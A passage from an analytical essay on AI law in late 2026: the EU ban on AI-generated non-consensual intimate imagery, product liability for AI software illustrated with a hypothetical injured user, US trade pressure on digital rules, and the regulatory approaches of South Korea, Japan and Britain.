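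### The ban on AI that undresses people

The amendments that delayed the high-risk rules also added a prohibition. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not sell or offer in the EU an AI system intended to make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

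The ban can also cover general-purpose image generators. A company is liable if such output is a foreseeable and repeatable result of its system and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it, such as filtering requests and acting on reports of misuse. Anyone who uses a system to make these images also breaks the law. Companies that break either ban face the Act's highest fines.

Legislators wrote in the preamble that the ban doesn't affect realistic, partially nude pictures in which intimate parts aren't visible. Many of the Grok pictures showed people in bikinis, so the ban wouldn't cover much of what caused the outcry, though other laws may.

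The scandal is nevertheless the obvious reason for the ban. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes*, reported in February that Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were among the countries that supported a ban because of Grok. The Commission's November 2025 proposal hadn't included one. Legislators were amending the AI Act for the sake of competitiveness when the scandal led them to make part of it stricter.

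### An injured user under the old and new law

The EU has kept a second, broader liability law, the revised Product Liability Directive. The EU adopted it in 2024, and member countries must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful.

In a hypothetical case, Marta pays for an app that runs on its developer's servers and uses AI to control her electric heater. One night, after a faulty update, the app leaves the heater on at full power. She burns her hand and loses €4,000 in wages. The heat ruins a €300 rug. Her doctor later diagnoses an anxiety disorder, and the therapy costs €1,500.

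| Question | Law based on the 1985 directive | Law based on the 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Unclear, because the directive was written for physical goods | Yes, even if it runs in the cloud |
| Does a bad update count? | Often not, if the product was safe when first sold | Yes, while the developer controls updates |
| Who proves the defect? | Marta | Marta, but a court can order disclosure and may presume a defect in a complex case |
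| The burn | €4,000, if she proves her case | €4,000 |
| The rug | Nothing, because property damage must exceed €500 | €300 |
| The therapy | Depends on national law | €1,500, if the condition is medically certified |

Marta could recover €5,800 under the new law but might recover nothing under the old one, because a court could decide that the app wasn't a product or that the defect arose too late. She would then have to prove that the developer had been careless, which the AI Liability Directive was supposed to make easier.

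The new directive doesn't cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses, so it doesn't help the woman who lost a flat. Verfassungsblog points out that a manufacturer may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for AI systems whose behaviour surprises even their developers.

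Harmful advice from chatbots is harder to classify. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states that software is a product but information isn't. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though a reader was hurt after following its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. If a chatbot gives the same advice, its developer can argue that it only supplied information, as the newspaper did. The injured user can answer that software which generates dangerous instructions is malfunctioning, like a heater that won't switch off. Courts will have to choose between these arguments, and their choice will decide whether the directive covers much of the harm that chatbots do.

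Protection will also arrive at different times for different products and countries. The directive applies only to products that go on the market after December 9, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so an app released this summer may stay under the old law until a major change makes it a new product. Germany's parliament passed its version in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government hadn't sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Consumers generally can't use an EU directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian in Marta's position might have to rely on the old law for a while.

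The EU dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive but kept its revised Product Liability Directive, even though a broad liability law earlier looked like the kind of rule that a government in a race would drop first. The Product Liability Directive was already law when the political mood changed, and it replaced a forty-year-old law that companies knew well. Legislators had also justified it partly by arguing that it would build trust and so encourage people to take up AI. The AI Liability Directive was only a proposal, so opponents could defeat it by doing nothing. This looks more like regulatory chill, in which governments hold back from making new rules, than a race to repeal existing ones.

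### American trade pressure

The United States has pressed other governments to loosen their digital rules. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

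The EU gave up less. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it promised not to adopt network fees, which would have made services such as Netflix pay European telecoms companies. The two sides also agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", a phrase each could interpret in its own way. The Commission insisted that its digital laws weren't part of the deal. Within days, Trump threatened new tariffs over digital rules, and in November the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked relief from steel tariffs to changes in those rules. Also in November, South Korea promised that its rules for online platforms wouldn't discriminate against American companies.

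None of these deals clearly removed a consumer protection. Canada's tax and the network fees were about who gets the money, and Korea's promise was mostly about competition policy. In December 2025 the EU still fined X €120 million, partly because the blue ticks it sold misled users about which accounts were genuine. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped write the EU's digital laws, from entering the country.

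The Digital Omnibus is the most likely exception, but the push for simplification began before Trump returned to office. Draghi published his report in September 2024, and EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" that November. EU officials deny that any foreign country influenced the package. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, which is critical of the changes, puts more weight on lobbying by large technology companies, many of them American. Those American companies and the US government wanted much the same changes, so their influence is difficult to separate.

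Trade pressure might affect enforcement instead. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, and within weeks it was asking companies about their safety practices. The Omnibus also makes it the main supervisor of chatbots whose developers built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. This takes power away from national regulators, such as the Irish one, which some scholars consider captured by industry. But the Commission, unlike an Italian consumer authority, also negotiates with Washington over tariffs, and might be tempted to go easy on an American chatbot to protect a deal on steel.

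### ITIF's argument and the European reply

ITIF makes a strategic case for American pressure, arguing that allies' digital rules take money and engineers away from American companies while Chinese companies catch up. Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the Digital Markets Act, the equivalent of 355 engineers working for a year. American companies have paid 83% of all GDPR fines, although they account for only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services. Chinese language models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1.

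These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The 355 engineers were about half a percent of Meta's roughly 70,000 employees, and the Digital Markets Act is a competition law. The 10% probably understates the role of American companies, because many sell to Europeans through Irish subsidiaries, whose sales don't count as imports from the United States. DeepSeek's largest gains were in developing countries, where EU law doesn't apply. A simpler explanation for those gains is that its new model was cheap and capable.

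European officials reply that their laws apply to everyone who sells in Europe. In May 2025, Ireland's privacy regulator fined Chinese-owned TikTok €530 million over transfers of Europeans' data to China. The officials also reject the idea that safety rules are an attack on innovation. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," van Sparrentak told Parliament in the October debate.

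ITIF's argument is stronger for markets outside Europe. If complying with European rules slows an American company's next model, the company will have a weaker product to sell in Brazil, where it faces a Chinese competitor that avoided Europe and did not have to comply. But this concern applies far more to limits on training data than to a notice that a chatbot is a machine.

### South Korea, Japan and Britain

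South Korea moved closest to the EU's approach. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and to label realistic deepfakes clearly. Large foreign providers need a representative in Korea. The law's stated aims include protecting people's rights and strengthening national competitiveness. To promote competitiveness, the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is also small, so enforcement is weaker than in the EU even though the rules are similar.

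Korea was much harsher about sexual deepfakes. In September 2024, after reports that students were sharing fake nudes of classmates and teachers on Telegram, its parliament made even possessing or watching them a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

Japan moved towards the American federal approach. Its AI law of May 2025 has no fines and no list of banned uses. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate when AI violates people's rights and then advise the company responsible. Officials said that Japan was falling behind in developing and using AI, and that they wanted to make the country the most AI-friendly in the world. They acknowledged that many Japanese people were uneasy about the technology, but decided that existing laws could deal with most harms. People harmed by AI in Japan therefore depend on older laws, such as those on defamation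 and privacy.

Britain has borrowed from both sides. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its Data (Use and Access) Act, passed that June, relaxed the limits on letting software make important decisions about people without human involvement. The government defended the Act by predicting it would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years.

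Yet the same Act made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. British ministers brought the offence into force in February 2026, soon after the Grok scandal, and promised to outlaw the tools as well. Like the EU's Omnibus, the Act loosened rules on automated decisions to promote growth and tightened rules on sexual images after public anger.
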